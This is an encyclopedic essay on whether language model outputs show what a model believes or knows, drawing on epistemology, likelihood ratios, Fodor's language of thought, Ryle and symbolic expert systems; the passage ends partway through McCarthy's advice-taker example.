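# Whether language model outputs are evidence of what the model believes or knows

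## Belief, knowledge and what counts as evidence of them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Most people use one as an assistant that answers typed questions in ordinary sentences. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the assistant will write "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A person who wrote that would normally be showing that she knew it, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the sentence shows about the model. Some hold that the model knows that Canberra is the capital. Others say only that the model believes it, meaning that it takes the claim to be true, whether or not it is justified in doing so. Many hold that the model merely produced words that were likely to follow the question, so the sentence is evidence about the texts it was trained on and not about anything it thinks.

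These readings conflict less than they seem to. A model picks its words by their probability, so the words it produces are fairly probable whether or not it believes the sentence. The deflationary reading therefore needs a further argument that the output merely reflects which words are probable. Whether a language model has beliefs at all is also a separate question from which beliefs its outputs (its answers, stated probabilities, written reasoning and decisions) reveal, if it has any. Someone could be quite sure that "Canberra" is what the model believes if it believes anything, and have no idea whether it believes anything.

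### Belief and degree of belief

Belief, in the philosopher's sense, is the state of taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Belief* (2006), stresses how little this demands. People believe that they have heads, or that there is a mug on the desk, without reflecting on it and without any of the doubt that "I believe so" suggests in conversation. What a person believes is a proposition, roughly whatever a sentence expresses: "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences and express the same one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the link to action that most accounts share. Believing a claim typically disposes one to act as if it were true, so that someone who believes that Canberra is the capital, and wants to see the parliament, doesn't book a flight to Sydney. (Theories of belief differ over whether it consists in a stored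 representation, in such dispositions or in a whole pattern of behaviour, and the differences matter a good deal for machines.)

Belief also comes in degrees. A degree of belief in a claim, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means certainty that the claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means thinking it equally likely to be true or false. Bets are the usual way to give the number a meaning. Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. She should then pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed, and her degree of belief that it is open is 0.75.

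A high degree of belief may not be enough for plain belief, as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may be 0.9999 confident that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright that her son is at school, though she is less confident of that. So even a perfect measurement of a system's degree of belief might not be enough to determine what it believes outright.

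### Knowledge

Knowledge requires more than belief. Nobody can know something false, and on the traditional view nobody can know something they don't believe. But even a true belief may not be knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a man flips a coin and feels confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. He turns out to be right, but he didn't know it would land tails.

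A justified belief can still be true by luck, so "justified true belief", which for a while looked like an adequate definition of knowledge, is not enough. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot and find real water there under a rock. They had a decent reason to believe that there was water, and there was, but the reason had nothing to do with the water. Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous in 1963, and no extra condition proposed since has won general acceptance. The point about luck has survived, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes philosophers from Bertrand Russell onwards in support of it. Knowledge is roughly true belief plus some condition that excludes luck.

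A teacher who asks how many of her students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just count those who answer "Vienna", without asking about their reasons. Some philosophers accept this as a genuine, lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief, while others call it loose talk. Machine learning researchers often use the word similarly, to mean the ability to produce or pick out correct answers.

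Colin Radford raised the other complication in 1966. In his example, Albert is quizzed on English history and thinks he is guessing, yet he gets most of the questions right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died (1603). Radford thought that Albert knew the date, because his record showed that he had learned it and never lost it, but didn't believe it, because he didn't trust his own answer. Either claim can be disputed. Perhaps Albert has a tacit belief, or perhaps an answer he can't vouch for isn't knowledge. But if Radford is right, a long run of correct answers, such as language models produce, could be good evidence of knowledge and poor evidence of belief.

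All of this concerns knowing *that* something is so. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing *how* to do something is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the difference with a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that he could swim that way. The beginner now knows a truth about how he could swim, but he may still be unable to swim. Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, in which a person grasps the relevant truth in a practical way. Critics find this notion of a practical grasp obscure.

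Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that makes the deflationary reading of the Canberra sentence more defensible. Perhaps the model has a skill, continuing texts about geography the way informed people do, that involves no belief about Australia. This skill would be procedural knowledge, which a system can have without containing any statement of it.

### How a language model produces text

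A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example "Who directed Fight Club?". The model computes the probabilities for the token after the question, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If the program draws "David", it adds "David" to the question and feeds the longer text back into the model. The next draw might then yield "Fincher". Every answer is produced by repeating these steps.

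The probabilities with which a model's tokens are sampled depend on the temperature, *T*, a number that the user or developer chooses. The network's last step turns a raw score *x* for each token into a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *x*/*T*. Suppose that the only possible tokens are "Canberra" and "Sydney" and that Canberra's score is higher by 1. Canberra then gets a probability of 0.73 at *T* = 1, 0.88 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.62 at *T* = 2. Changing the temperature therefore changes how often the model gives the right answer, even though its learned parameters stay the same.

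The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust its weights slightly after each prediction to reduce the error. The resulting network continues text well but is bad at holding a conversation. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, developers therefore train it further on example conversations and people's rankings of rival answers, which turns it into an assistant that favours helpful and accurate replies. The assistant still produces text by repeatedly drawing the next token from a set of probabilities.

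As a language model processes a text, each layer of the network computes numbers called activations, which lead to the output probabilities. Researchers can record these activations, train small classifiers to detect properties from them, and alter them to see how the output changes. Activations are therefore a source of evidence besides the model's words, like a brain scan of a person but far more complete.

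*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a language model's probabilities concern the next token, whereas a degree of belief attaches to a whole proposition. The probabilities are therefore not degrees of belief, even though both are numbers between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.73 on "Canberra" is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next in this text. If the text is a comedy sketch about a bad geography student, "Sydney" may well deserve the higher probability, even though Canberra is the capital of Australia.

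### The likelihood ratio

What would it take, then, for the sentence to be evidence that the model believes what it says? A standard answer comes from probability theory. An observation supports one hypothesis over a rival if the observation is more probable on the first hypothesis than on the rival, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets this out as the general law of likelihood. With *p* for the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the ratio is

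P(says *p* | believes *p*) / P(says *p* | does not believe *p*).

The bar means "given that". Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that before seeing any answer an observer gives 0.5 to the hypothesis that the model believes *p*. She thinks that a model with the belief would write the sentence with probability 0.9, and a model without it with probability 0.3. The ratio is 3. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability that the model believes *p* is

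(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Now suppose that a model without the belief would also write the sentence with probability 0.9. The ratio is then 1, and the observer's probability that the model has the belief stays at 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. The sentence is as fluent and true as before, but it is not evidence of belief. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio, so an odd remark that a model with the belief would make with probability 0.09, and one without it with probability 0.03, is exactly as good evidence as the first answer was.

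The top number is below 1 even for people, because a belief leads someone to say so only in conditions that favour sincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps it to himself. For a model, the relevant conditions include the temperature, the wording of the question and whether the user has asked for fiction. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) therefore treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single output reflects only noisily.

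Asking the model again may add little evidence. Suppose a model without the belief has a 0.3 chance of writing the sentence each time, and a model with it has a 0.9 chance. If the answers are independent, two answers of "Canberra" multiply the odds that the model has the belief by nine and raise the observer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. But the 0.3 may instead mean that three in ten of the models without the belief have memorized the sentence and produce it almost every time. In that case a second "Canberra" is nearly certain after the first, whether or not the model has the belief, and a hundred repetitions are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

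### Three ways of not believing

"Does not believe *p*" covers three possibilities. The model might believe the opposite, that Canberra is not the capital. It might have no view. Or, like a dictionary, it might not be the kind of thing that has beliefs. The probability of the model producing the sentence differs greatly across these possibilities, so the 0.3 above has to be an average over them, weighted by how plausible each one is. Statisticians call such a hypothesis composite, and the strict school known as likelihoodists won't assign it a likelihood because they consider the weights too subjective. Their objection has some force here, as one way of filling in the numbers shows.

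| Hypothesis | Probability before the answer | Chance of writing the sentence | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that Canberra is the capital | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Believes that it is not | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Has no view | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Is not a believer at all | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The average chance of the answer over the three unbelieving rows is 0.3, and the probability of belief rises to 0.75 as before. All of that gain comes from the rows where the model thinks otherwise or has no view. The answer doesn't help distinguish belief from the possibility that the model has no beliefs of any kind. Belief is five times as probable as that possibility both before and after the answer, and the possibility itself rises from 0.10 to 0.15. A more sceptical observer, who puts nine tenths of the unbelieving half on that row, gets an average of 0.825 and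 ends with a probability of belief of 0.52. The two observers agree about how every sort of model would behave, but they disagree about what sort of thing a language model is likely to be, and the answer can't settle that disagreement.

The 0.90 in the bottom row results from how the network was trained, not from the choice of example. People who believed that Canberra is the capital wrote much of the text that the network learned to predict, and training makes its output more like theirs. To the extent that training succeeds, a system without beliefs will write what a believer would have written, so even a cleverer question about Australia would not distinguish the two.

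Ordinary questioning works much better for the middle rows. If the model believes that Sydney is the capital, its answers should reflect this when someone rephrases the question or asks it to plan a visit to parliament. A model with no view should give inconsistent answers or agree with whatever the user suggests. However, "no view" can mean either that someone has weighed a question and left it open or that they never considered it. *Suspended Judgment* argues that being undecided is an attitude in its own right, not just the absence of belief. A model could be undecided in this sense only if it were capable of attitudes.

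Deciding whether a language model can have beliefs takes a different kind of argument, one that starts from an account of what belief is and asks whether the model fits it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a sceptical argument of this kind, based almost entirely on how models are made and how they process information rather than on their answers. It argues that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models might have would be about statistical correlations between tokens. On that view, a model has no beliefs about the city of Canberra, even if it answers questions about Canberra well.

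The argument from the training objective is the right kind of argument, but it is open to an objection from Millière and Buckner. They call it the redescription fallacy to infer that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training objective shaped the model but doesn't fully describe it. Natural selection, similarly, rewarded leaving descendants, yet people have beliefs about many other things. Later training also rewards things besides prediction, including accuracy. The objection doesn't show that models have beliefs, only that the training objective alone can't prove they lack them. Researchers also have to study the trained model, including its activations. The model's answers, taken together, may then count as evidence too, because on some theories, to have beliefs is to show a sufficiently coherent pattern of behaviour. But that evidence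 depends on the theory, and the same pattern won't persuade a critic who rejects it.

### Evidence for the claim itself

Someone who asks a model about Australia usually wants to know about Australia. For her the relevant ratio is a different one:

P(says *p* | *p* is true) / P(says *p* | *p* is false).

A model's output can be evidence of a fact whether or not the model believes it. If assistants rarely name a city as a capital when it isn't one, then an assistant's answer of "Canberra" is good evidence that Canberra is Australia's capital. Tree rings are likewise good evidence of a tree's age, though trees have no beliefs.

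A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives 80 per cent confidence are true. Keeling and Street note that calibrated numbers are enough for a practical purpose such as limiting misinformation, whether or not they reflect any underlying degree of belief. They also quote a warning from researchers in the field that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This would be harmless to the user but a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn the model's own degree of belief, because the imitation would produce the same numbers as a real degree of belief.

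A model's answers can also be strong evidence of what it believes but worthless as evidence of what is true. For example, a model might call Sydney the capital of Australia however the question is phrased, send travellers there to see the parliament, and offer long odds against Canberra. If models have beliefs, this one very probably has a false belief about Australia's capital.

Formal proof is the clearest case where a claim can be verified without knowing what its author believes. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules of inference. If the proof passes and the checker works properly, the theorem follows from the axioms. This holds whether a mathematician, a language model or a random symbol generator wrote the proof, and even if the author doubted the theorem or had no beliefs at all.

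## Whether knowledge must be stored in sentence-like form

A proof checker stores its axioms and rules as strings of symbols and checks a proof by comparing the shapes of those strings. For decades, many AI researchers assumed that anything that knows facts must work roughly this way, with sentences inside it that state what it knows. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith stated this assumption precisely and called it the knowledge representation hypothesis. It implies that a system that knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia contains something like a sentence saying so. If the hypothesis is false, a system could know this fact, and even state it, without containing any such sentence.

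### Smith's hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, any intelligent process that runs on a mechanism has parts that outside observers naturally read as propositions stating what the process knows. These parts also cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge, and they do so through their form alone, regardless of what anyone takes them to mean.

Smith's example is a process that seems to know that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. People would credit it with this knowledge because of how it answered questions about where dinosaurs probably lived, or how it responded to suggestions about why they died out. According to the hypothesis, the best explanation of how the process works would include an ingredient that observers read as "dinosaurs were warm-blooded", and that same ingredient would cause the process to answer as it does.

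Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose a robot carries an encyclopedia on a disk that none of its programs ever open. Anyone who takes out the disk can read that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the text isn't part of what the robot knows, because it has no effect on the robot. A rubber band has an inner structure that makes it stretch when pulled, but nobody explains this by reading the structure as a statement about stretching. The same part must also meet both conditions. If the robot also had an unrelated circuit that sent it to Canberra whenever someone said "capital of Australia", it would contain a readable statement and a cause of the right behaviour, but in separate parts.

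The requirement about form keeps the explanation from being circular. If an inner reader had to understand the stored sentences, the explanation would also have to account for that reader's understanding. Smith's inner process reacts only to the sentences' shapes. He remarks that the interpreter for the programming language LISP evaluates (+ 2 3) and returns 5 without knowing that the numeral 2 stands for the number two.

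Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that nothing can know anything without such parts, from a weak version, that it is possible to build a knower that has them. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one too, though he thought the idea deserved careful study. A successful program full of stored facts could support only the weak version. The strong version needs an argument about knowers in general, and the best-known such argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

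### Fodor's argument for a language of thought

Fodor set out his view in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and extended the argument in 1988 with Zenon Pylyshyn. He held that to believe something is to have a sentence in the head that plays the right role there (a form of representationalism about belief). The sentence isn't in English. It belongs to an inner code, often called Mentalese, which people have whether or not they can speak. Fodor's first reason is that thought is productive:

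1. People can think indefinitely many different thoughts, including ones that nobody has had before.
2. A brain is finite, so it can't hold a separate ready-made item for every thought.
3. A finite stock of parts can yield indefinitely many combinations if the rules for combining them also apply to their own results, as when "Ann believes that" goes in front of any sentence at all.
4. So the best explanation is that thoughts consist of reusable parts, and that what a thought means depends on its parts and their arrangement.

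Sentences are built in this way. But the first premise is an idealisation, since nobody lives long enough to have more than a finite number of thoughts. A critic could hold that a very large finite stock would be enough.

The argument from systematicity starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It doesn't require infinitely many thoughts. If the two thoughts were separate items, there should be people who can think one and not the other, just as a tourist with a phrasebook can learn one Hungarian sentence and no others. Such people don't seem to exist, which is what one would expect if both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement.

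Fodor's remaining premise is that reasoning follows the form of what a person thinks. Someone who believes that it is cold and wet can conclude that it is wet, and the same step from "P and Q" to "Q" works for any other pair of claims. Logicians had shown that rules that depend only on the shapes of formulas can be guaranteed to lead from truths to truths, and Alan Turing had shown that a machine can follow such rules. If thoughts are inner sentences, a brain can therefore move from one to the next by purely physical steps and still reason sensibly. Aydede's *Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes this as a syntactic engine driving a semantic engine.

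All of this is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the rival explanations.

### Networks and maps

Connectionists model thinking with networks of simple linked units and hold that most of a network's knowledge lies in the strengths of the links. On their view, a thought is a pattern of activity across many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a mere pattern has no parts to rearrange. Paul Smolensky answered in 1990 with a method for giving patterns structure.

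Let (1, 2) stand for John, (3, 1) for Mary, (0.6, 0.8) for the role of the lover and (−0.8, 0.6) for the role of the beloved. To put a person in a role, multiply each of the person's numbers by each of the role's. Then add up the results for the two people. This gives:

- John loves Mary: (−1.8, 2.6, 0.4, 2.2)
- Mary loves John: (1.0, 3.0, −1.0, 2.0)

Every number in both lists depends on both people, so none stands for John alone. A network can still recover the lover from the first list by multiplying each pair of numbers by the lover role's numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and adding the products: −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1, and 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), represents John. Such a network can represent both thoughts using the same components, without an inner sentence in which "John" is a separate piece.

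Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that in a written sentence the word "John" is physically there and can have effects, whereas in Smolensky's sums John is only recoverable. They added that one could equally well build a network that represents one of the two thoughts and not the other, so connectionism doesn't explain why minds are always systematic. This second complaint proves too much. A programmer could also write a symbolic system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John", so inner sentences don't guarantee systematicity either. The complaint about causes is harder to answer, though the recovery calculation does respond in a regular way to what John contributed to the sum. A defender of Fodor can also say that such a network simply implements a language of thought in an unusual medium. But then "sentence-like" means little more than "structured", and the claim that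 someone could in principle find the sentences has gone. (Whether trained networks have parts that meet Smith's conditions is a matter for experiment.)

Maps are another alternative to sentence-like storage. They are systematic, since a map that can show the library north of the pub can also show the pub north of the library. As Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007, a few symbols can also be arranged on a map in indefinitely many ways. A map of ten towns fixes all 45 distances between pairs of them, so moving one town changes nine distances at once, while a list of sentences would need nine corrections. But ordinary maps have no obvious way to show some things that sentences express easily, such as that the library is either north or south of the pub, or that if the pub is shut the library is open.

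Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, argue that much of the brain's representation is map-like. In the visual cortex, neighbouring columns of neurons respond to neighbouring regions of the visual field, and damage to these neurons impairs behaviour towards the things they respond to. Such a system can also represent what it isn't currently receiving. The eye has no receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, but the visual system fills in the missing patch from its surroundings. These neural states represent things and guide action, but Piccinini and Hetherington point out that they typically can't be negated or joined by "or" the way sentences can. A clause such as "that there is an edge there now" expresses what they represent only imperfectly.

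Fodor's argument makes a good case for structured representation but a weaker one for sentences. His best evidence for sentences is that people reason with "not", "if" and "or". But people may not do all their thinking in this form, and other animals find their way home without any sign of it.

### Ryle's regress and Carroll's tortoise

Connectionists and defenders of map-like representation disagree with Fodor about the format of knowledge. Gilbert Ryle had earlier attacked the more basic idea that people act intelligently because they first consider some truth or rule and then apply it, which he called the intellectualist legend. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Ryle (1945) argued that this idea leads to a regress. A person can consider rules well or badly, for example by thinking of the wrong rule, or of the right one too late. If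 every intelligent act required considering a rule first, then considering that rule intelligently would require considering another, and no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where people can get money only by borrowing it, so nobody ever has any to lend.

Ryle makes the same point without the infinite series in his example of two chess players. A good player teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player can recite them all from memory but still plays badly, because he can't tell which maxim fits the position or can't apply it. Adding a maxim about when to apply the others won't help, since he would have to apply that one too.

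An obvious reply is that the good player follows the maxims without consulting them. Fodor took this line in 1968, suggesting that know-how might consist in running through tacit instructions, as a computer does when it multiplies. A computer is built to carry out each instruction without first consulting another, so the regress stops there. Ryle had anticipated a version of this reply and called it a shuffle. Even if the good player did "implicitly" acknowledge the maxims, he said, that wouldn't explain why he uses them well. This objection is fair if the maxims are supposed to be the whole explanation, but Fodor's account also includes a machine that runs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* also makes clear that by "knowledge-that" Ryle meant here considering recipes, maxims and the like in order to guide action. Smith's inner process considers nothing,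 so the regress doesn't refute his hypothesis.

It does, however, show that something besides stored sentences has to do the work, and a short dialogue published in 1895 shows this even more clearly. In Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third length.

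Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise declines because it hasn't accepted (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes C in his notebook, and the Tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept Z, because it hasn't accepted (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one such steps.

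The Tortoise accepts every sentence Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion. A rule of inference therefore can't be just another stored sentence. Ryle, who said he had seen no successful solution to the puzzle, concluded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to move from some facts to others. A programmer can store the rule "from P and if-P-then-Q, infer Q" as text, but some other part of the program must then apply it, and at least one part must run without another part interpreting it.

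Smith's hypothesis allows for this, since it requires only part of an intelligent process to consist of sentence-like structures. But it also requires those structures to give an account of the knowledge that the whole process exhibits. If the ability to reason is a kind of knowledge, as Ryle thought, some of the process's knowledge lies in the machinery rather than in those structures. Defenders of the hypothesis must either deny that this ability is knowledge or limit their claim to knowledge of facts.

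### Chess queens and zebras

Daniel Dennett argued that the limited claim also fails. In a 1977 review of Fodor's book, he reported that the designer of one chess program had said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, since an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program contained no statement, at any level, that the queen should come out early.

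Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes how this could happen. Suppose the program considers moves by its least valuable pieces first and considers queen moves only if it finds nothing acceptable. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, because the programmer designed it for the middle of the game. Few moves are aggressive early in the game, so the program rejects the other pieces' moves and gets to the queen too soon. The cause might also lie partly outside the program. Perhaps it uses weak tactics to try to control the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them so that only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that in this case early queen moves are really the opponent's goal.

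Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, sums up Dennett's distinctive position as the denial that beliefs and desires have to be internal states that cause behaviour. For Dennett, it is enough that describing a system as having a belief predicts what it does better than other manageable descriptions. On this view, the chess program could believe that it should get its queen out early. Cummins answers that it has no such belief. The program does have beliefs, or something like them, about where the pieces are, because it represents their positions and uses these representations as premises when it works out a move. It can't use "the queen should come out early" as a premise or weigh it against evidence, so the phrase only describes the program's behaviour.

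If the program stored the advice as a sentence and consulted it, a programmer could delete that sentence and the program would stop bringing its queen out early. In Cummins's version, the programmer would have to change the order in which the program considers pieces, or how it scores aggression, which would alter much of its other play. So Dennett's example shows that a useful belief-like description can be true of a system that stores no matching sentence. This conclusion applies to beliefs themselves only if being usefully described in this way is enough for having a belief.

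Another of Dennett's examples concerns people, whose beliefs are harder to deny. Most people believed that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild before they had ever thought about it. They also believe that zebras don't wear hats, that no zebra weighs more than the Moon, and endlessly many similar things, which are too many for anyone to store as separate sentences.

Fodor's side can answer that people store a core of beliefs and derive the rest when needed. A person who stores "wild animals don't wear clothes" and "an overcoat is a piece of clothing" hardly needs to store separately that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. This answer works in many cases, but it makes it hard to say what people already believe. Most adults could work out that 17 × 23 is 391, yet few of them believed it before doing the multiplication. Fodor's side must therefore count a consequence as a belief only if the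 person would reach it quickly and easily, and "quickly" has no sharp boundary. Deriving beliefs also requires an ability to draw conclusions, which, as Carroll's Tortoise showed, can't consist of stored sentences alone.

One can reject stored sentences without accepting Dennett's view that useful prediction is enough. Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, argued that states of knowledge can be real features of a system, potentially as robust as any that science describes, and that a language of thought is only one of many ways a system might use them. This seems right in the zebra case. People really do know that zebras don't wear coats, and their surprise at seeing one in a coat would be evidence of this, but it doesn't follow that the knowledge has the form of a sentence.

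### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Ryle concluded that knowing how can't be reduced to knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it can, starting from the grammar of ordinary sentences. Schwartz and Drayson lay out the steps of this argument in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" contains a buried question, roughly "how can she ride a bicycle?" On a standard theory of such sentences, Hannah knows the answer if she knows some proposition that answers the question. So she knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way *w* that she knows to be a way she can ride a bicycle.

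The beginner at the swimming lesson shows that this isn't enough, because he knows that the way the instructor demonstrates is a way he could swim, yet he doesn't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that Hannah must think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation". They say little about what this is, except that it requires complex dispositions, presumably including dispositions to pedal and steer correctly. Ryle could object that these dispositions are what he meant by knowing how.

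Critics have also cited the case of HM, a patient whose surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to relieve his epilepsy. HM could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, yet over ten trials he learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Psychologists later distinguished declarative memory, which HM had largely lost the ability to form, from procedural memory, which he could still acquire. The philosopher Michael Devitt took this to show that people can gain know-how without learning any facts. Stanley replied that procedural memory might consist of propositions about ways of acting. Schwartz and Drayson answer that Stanley has shown only that this is possible, and that the question is whether the best scientific account of procedural memory needs such propositions.

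Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, it wouldn't follow that Hannah has sentences about cycling in her head. As Schwartz and Drayson explain, a person might know a proposition by having certain dispositions, by being in a state with certain causes and effects, or by storing an inner representation. Intellectualism is a view about what people know, while Smith's hypothesis is about how they store it, so someone could accept either and reject the other.

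Knowing a fact might also reduce to knowing how to do something. Ryle imagines a man who once worked out how far it is from Oxford to Henley and can still recite the figure in a list of distances. Suppose it is 23 miles, and someone tells him that Nettlebed is on the road, 5 miles before Henley. If he can't say that Nettlebed is 18 miles from Oxford, Ryle thinks we should say that he no longer knows the distance to Henley. Ryle calls this "museum-possession" of the fact, and he thinks real knowledge requires being able to use it.

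Piccinini and Hetherington go further and treat knowing-that as a kind of knowing-how. On their account, to know that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to know how to represent this fact, base the representation on the fact itself, store traces of it and use it to guide action, and to exercise this know-how. The know-how must be exercised because someone who knows how to multiply can work out that 17 × 23 is 391, but she doesn't know it until she has done the calculation. Their account explains better than Stanley and Williamson's why a fact that someone can only recite seems so little like knowledge. It still requires stored representations, since knowing how to represent something involves representing it, but it drops the assumption that they must be sentences.

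### Explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge

Philosophers often call unstored knowledge "implicit" or "tacit", but they use the words in different ways. An appliance-repair example from Cummins can illustrate the scheme Dennett proposed in 1983. A kettle won't start, and the repairer checks whether it's plugged in. How might she have known to do that?

Her knowledge is *explicit* if her memory contains a rule such as "if an appliance won't start, check the plug", and she uses it. It is *implicit* if her memory contains only "an unplugged appliance won't start", so that what she should do follows from this and her wish to get the kettle working. It is *tacit* if she has no such sentence at all and her hand simply goes to the plug. A computer's counterpart of the tacit case is an instruction in its program that it executes without having the instruction in memory as something to reason about.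 (AI researchers once argued at length over whether to store knowledge as facts or as procedures, and Cummins says they settled on whatever suited the programmer.)

A repairer who has to reason from the fact about unplugged appliances will be slower than one who acts from habit, and will make different mistakes. Suppose the shop starts to sell kettles with batteries. A repairer with an explicit rule can add an exception as soon as she hears of it, while one with only a habit may reach for a plug that isn't there until practice changes the habit. Cummins concludes that merely executing an instruction isn't knowledge, because the instruction isn't available for reasoning or for testing against evidence. Ryle would have called the habit a case of knowing what to do. Both can agree about what the habit does and doesn't allow her to do, which is more useful to know than whether it counts as knowledge.

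Linguists use "tacit" differently. Noam Chomsky held that speakers know the grammar of their language even though they can't state its rules. According to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* calls the received view, speakers have an explicit internal representation of those rules. In this sense, the repairer could know the plug rule tacitly even if her brain stored it explicitly, as long as she couldn't bring it to mind. Piccinini and Hetherington call a representation explicit if a person can easily put it into words. By that standard, a repairer who readily says "check the plug first" has explicit knowledge, however her brain stores it. "Explicit" can therefore describe either how someone stores a fact or how easily she can state it.

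A rule can fit someone's behaviour without being something she knows. Physicists can write equations that describe how a cyclist rounds a corner, but the cyclist doesn't know them, even tacitly. A rule that correctly predicts what the repairer does could be like those equations, so we need a further reason to credit her with tacit knowledge of it.

### What a statement shows about storage

Suppose the repairer says, "When a kettle won't start, I check the plug." She may be reporting a stored rule, working it out on the spot from what she knows about electricity, or describing a habit of twenty years. She would be equally likely to say this in each case, so her statement is almost no evidence about whether she has stored that sentence. It may still be good evidence that she knows to check the plug.

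Ryle's question about Nettlebed is more informative than asking for the same fact again, because it distinguishes someone who can use a fact from someone who can only recite it. But a person who stores sentences and a person who stores a map could both work out the 18 miles, so the answer doesn't show which of them is responding. To tell them apart, an observer would need subtler evidence, such as which errors occur together and how a single correction affects answers to other questions, or would need to examine directly how the person stores the information.

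A system's failure to report a rule is also weak evidence that it hasn't stored the rule. Smith points out that even if a process consists of sentence-like structures that an inner mechanism reads, there is no reason to think that the process as a whole can inspect them. A system could store the rule about plugs in plain symbols and act on it, yet be unable to report it. It could also report a rule that it doesn't follow, as Ryle's stupid chess player does with his memorized maxims.

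The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might likewise express something that a system stores as a sentence, as part of a map, or only in the strengths of many connections. An investigator who looks inside and finds no such sentence can't conclude that the system lacks the knowledge unless she already accepts the strong version of Smith's hypothesis. If she does find one, she still has to show that it affects what the system does, because the robot with the unread encyclopedia also contains one.

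## Symbolic knowledge bases and expert systems

From the late 1950s, some AI researchers tried to build programs that acted on stored sentences. They kept facts and rules in a knowledge base, a store written in a formal language, and had a separate program draw conclusions from it. An investigator can look up the statements behind such a system's answer, delete one and see whether the answer changes. The system's answers should therefore be good evidence of what it knows, if any machine's are.

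### McCarthy's advice taker

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) described the "advice taker", a program not yet built, which he had presented at a conference in December 1958. Users would improve its behaviour by telling it things in logical sentences, and would need little or no knowledge of its inner workings. McCarthy held that a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it. He said a program had common sense if it deduced for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

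In his example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program has these facts:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home)
- at(home, county) and at(airport, county)
- walkable(home) and drivable(county)

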